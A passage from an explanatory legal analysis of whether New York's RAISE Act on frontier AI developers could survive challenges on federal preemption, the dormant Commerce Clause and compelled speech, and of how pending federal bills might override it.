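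In 2023 President Joe Biden used an executive order under the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that New York later adopted. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, eleven months before Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used another existing power, export controls, to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its frontier model Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model. Export controls have the force of law, but a developer can obey both them and the RAISE Act. New York lets developers redact published documents to protect national security or to comply with federal law.

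The act has no general clause giving federal law precedence. Under the amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, its duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws. The act allows the use of a federal standard only for incident reports, not for safety frameworks, risk summaries or registration. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then breaks it also violates New York law.

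### Interstate commerce

Where Congress has not legislated, a challenger can invoke the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine courts infer from Congress's constitutional power over trade between the states. It bars states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses or unduly burdening interstate trade.

The challenger's best argument is that New York's rules affect work done in San Francisco before a model has any users. A developer trains one model, offers it nationwide and writes one safety framework for it, because a separate framework for New York would not be sensible. DWT, in an analysis that Mondaq republished, expected federal officials to argue that New York was effectively dictating how developers manage their models worldwide.

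*Ross* is the main obstacle to this argument. California imports nearly all of its pork, so most of the cost of its law fell on farmers elsewhere. The justices still rejected a near-automatic rule against state laws with large effects outside the state.

The justices were more divided about burdens on trade. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can strike down even a law that treats everyone equally if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Six justices in *Ross* preserved that test, and five thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The producers still lost because Justice Amy Coney Barrett, one of those five, thought judges could not weigh economic costs against California's moral interest in animal welfare. An AI developer could argue that safety benefits are easier to weigh.

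New York would reply that the extra burden is small. The largest developers must already publish safety frameworks under California's SB 53, and the amendment narrowed the differences between the two laws, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains. The remaining differences, chiefly faster incident reports, registration and fees, are modest for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The act also appears not to cover a model that a company develops and uses only inside its California offices.

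The act favours New Yorkers in one provision, which exempts academic research at colleges and universities "in New York State" but not at those elsewhere, such as Stanford or MIT. A court is unlikely to strike down the whole act over this exemption, because universities do not compete with companies such as OpenAI in the market for frontier models. Under the amendment, courts must also preserve the rest of the law if they strike down a part.

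New York would have a weaker case if its new office wrote much stricter rules. Bullock, who favours strong AI safety laws, wrote that "practical and constitutional limitations" may prevent a New York agency from regulating Californian companies as closely as the US Commerce Department could.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Unlike a preemption claim, a First Amendment objection does not depend on any competing federal law. If New York's reporting duties violated the First Amendment, Congress could not authorize them or impose the same duties itself.

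Supreme Court precedents can support both sides. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the court allowed states to make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, as long as the requirement reasonably serves a state interest and is not unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centres post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. The notices concerned services that the centres did not provide, and the subject was controversial.

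A challenger would argue that catastrophic risk from AI is also a matter of opinion. Experts disagree about how likely it is, yet New York requires a company to assess it, describe its response and publish the result. DWT expected the federal government to say that this requirement forces developers to adopt a state's "ideological" safety standards. Two 2024 rulings by the federal appeals court that covers California would help the challenger. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that companies report on the risk of their online services exposing children to harmful material. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it ruled against a requirement that social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech.

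New York has a good reply to the ideology charge, because the act does not tell developers what to conclude. A company may write that its model poses no serious risk if it believes this in good faith and has reasonable grounds. The reports also concern the company's own product and the danger of physical harm or property damage, whereas the two California laws pressed companies to take positions on other people's lawful speech.

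The courts that would hear a challenge in New York have also been fairly receptive to disclosure laws. In 2009 the federal appeals court there upheld New York City's rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts. In October 2025 a Manhattan trial judge, Jed Rakoff, dismissed a retailers' challenge to a state law that makes businesses tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Both laws require only short factual statements, however, and a risk assessment calls for much more judgment.

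The closest test so far involves California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their generative AI systems. xAI sued, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. A federal trial judge refused to block the law while the case continued. The ruling helps New York only modestly, because it was preliminary and because a description of training data is more factual than an assessment of catastrophic risk.

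The most serious constitutional objection to the RAISE Act is probably that it compels speech. This objection applies more strongly to the requirements to publish frameworks and risk summaries than to registration or confidential incident reports, which a court could leave in force even if it struck down the publication requirements.

### "Truthful outputs" and the two commissions

Trump's complaint about laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" hardly fits the RAISE Act, which bans false statements by developers, not by their chatbots. A challenger could argue less directly that the act leads models to withhold true information. Developers must describe how they reduce catastrophic risks and then follow their own frameworks. Many reduce those risks partly by training models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, and a refusal can withhold true information. But New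 York does not prescribe refusals or any other safeguard, and declining to answer a question is not the same as giving a false answer. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that is already publicly available in much the same form.

Even the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's AI policy, wanted a federal framework to distinguish protections such as transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

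The Federal Trade Commission would struggle to override the act. Its governing statute prohibits deceptive business practices, but states have long enforced their own consumer laws alongside it. Ropes & Gray wrote that courts have not traditionally treated the prohibition as overriding state law. States could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. The policy statement that Trump ordered would only set out the commission's interpretation of the statute, which judges could reject.

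Congress gave the Federal Communications Commission authority over communications, not AI models. One provision lets the commission preempt state laws that prevent companies from offering telecommunications services, but the RAISE Act does not do that. Ropes & Gray pointed out that Trump's order does not explain how the provision could extend to AI.

Two appeals court rulings weaken the commission's position. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the court in Washington held that the commission cannot preempt state law where it has no authority to regulate. The federal appeals court for New York used similar reasoning in 2024 to uphold a state law requiring cheap broadband for low-income households. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, have opposed the commission's efforts to preempt state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption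 Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

Trump also told the attorney general to look for state laws that "existing Federal regulations" preempt, but he did not name any such regulations.

### Who could sue

To sue in federal court, a party needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the court can remedy. The companies covered by the RAISE Act could show this most easily, because they face compliance costs and fines. States are generally immune from private lawsuits, but under *Ex parte Young* (1908) a company can sue the official who enforces a law, here Letitia James, to stop her from applying it. A company facing a credible threat of enforcement can sue without breaking the law first. It could also wait for James to sue it and then raise its objections in defence.

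The United States can sue a state directly, and state immunity does not block the suit. The Justice Department has challenged immigration laws in Texas and Iowa this way, arguing that they conflicted with federal immigration law. Courts usually accept that the federal government has an interest in enforcing its own statutes. But it has no such statute to enforce against the RAISE Act, and Ropes & Gray expected judges to examine more closely whether the government has standing to sue, because Trump's order acknowledges that no national standard exists.

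The compelled-speech argument would be especially awkward for the Justice Department to bring alone, because the companies are the ones New York requires to speak. The department also could not join a company's suit the way it joined the Colorado case. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join private suits over certain kinds of unequal treatment, including by race and sex, but not disputes over speech or commerce. The department could still support a company by filing a statement of interest, as it did in Minnesota.

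### What Congress could do

Congress can override the RAISE Act by statute. On 20 March 2026, the White House asked it to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" while leaving states some of their powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. That request has no legal force. A bill based on it would probably be written to override the RAISE Act, because the administration opposes state rules on AI development.

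Members of Congress were already divided over how much state AI law to preempt. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, proposed a federal minimum that would override only conflicting state laws and allow stronger ones, according to Reed Smith's *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption*. If that reading is right, New York could keep most of its act under her proposal. House Democrats introduced a rival bill, the GUARDRAILS Act, to protect states' right to make their own AI laws.

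The most detailed proposal came on 4 June from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft Great American AI Act would have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Bullock quotes its definition of development, which includes deciding before release whether a model meets safety thresholds. New York requires developers to describe how they make a nearly identical decision.

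Lawyers disagreed about how many other state laws the draft would override. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* expected many to survive, including those on companion chatbots. Bullock thought some chatbot laws might fall, because companies could realistically comply only by changing how they train their models. But both considered the RAISE Act at risk, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* expected the draft to affect it and similar laws in California and Illinois the most. New York might have argued that its reporting duties for released models concerned "post-deployment activities", which the draft left to the states.

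The draft would have replaced New York's rules with similar and sometimes stricter ones. Large developers would have needed outside audits every six months, which the RAISE Act does not require, and would have had to report more incidents in which no one was hurt. But they would have had fifteen days instead of 72 hours to file most reports, and New York's register of developers had no federal equivalent. The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

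Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Obernolte's office promised a "uniform national standard" for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's "narrower preemption" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

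Narrower preemption may not help New York much, because the RAISE Act covers two of the bill's three subjects, transparency and incident reporting. According to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, the bill would stop states from creating "new substantive obligations" in those areas. If "new" means adopted after the federal law, the RAISE Act could survive, but New York could not add the audits proposed in RAISE Act 2.0. If it means anything beyond the federal requirements, much of the existing act would be preempted. The sponsors' promise of a single standard supports the second reading.

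James could still have a role under the FRONTIER Act, because state attorneys general could opt in to enforcing its penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a developer's activities when there is an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). That power is closer to the release ban Hochul removed than anything left in New York's law. The bill went to two House committees on the day of its introduction, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and has not become law.

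In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws. They had not published a text, so its exact effect on the RAISE Act was unclear. The bill would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By the end of that month, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that Congress looked unlikely to pass any AI safety law before the November elections.

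House plans from November would instead keep state laws that are stronger than the federal rules. New York could then keep its 72-hour deadline even if Congress chose fifteen days. The midterm elections probably improved the plans' chances, since Democrats will control both chambers from January. Trump could still veto a bill that left too much to the states. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought the elections could bring a federal standard but would not end the patchwork of state laws.

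The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The current Congress ends two days later, and any bill that has not passed by then will expire, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
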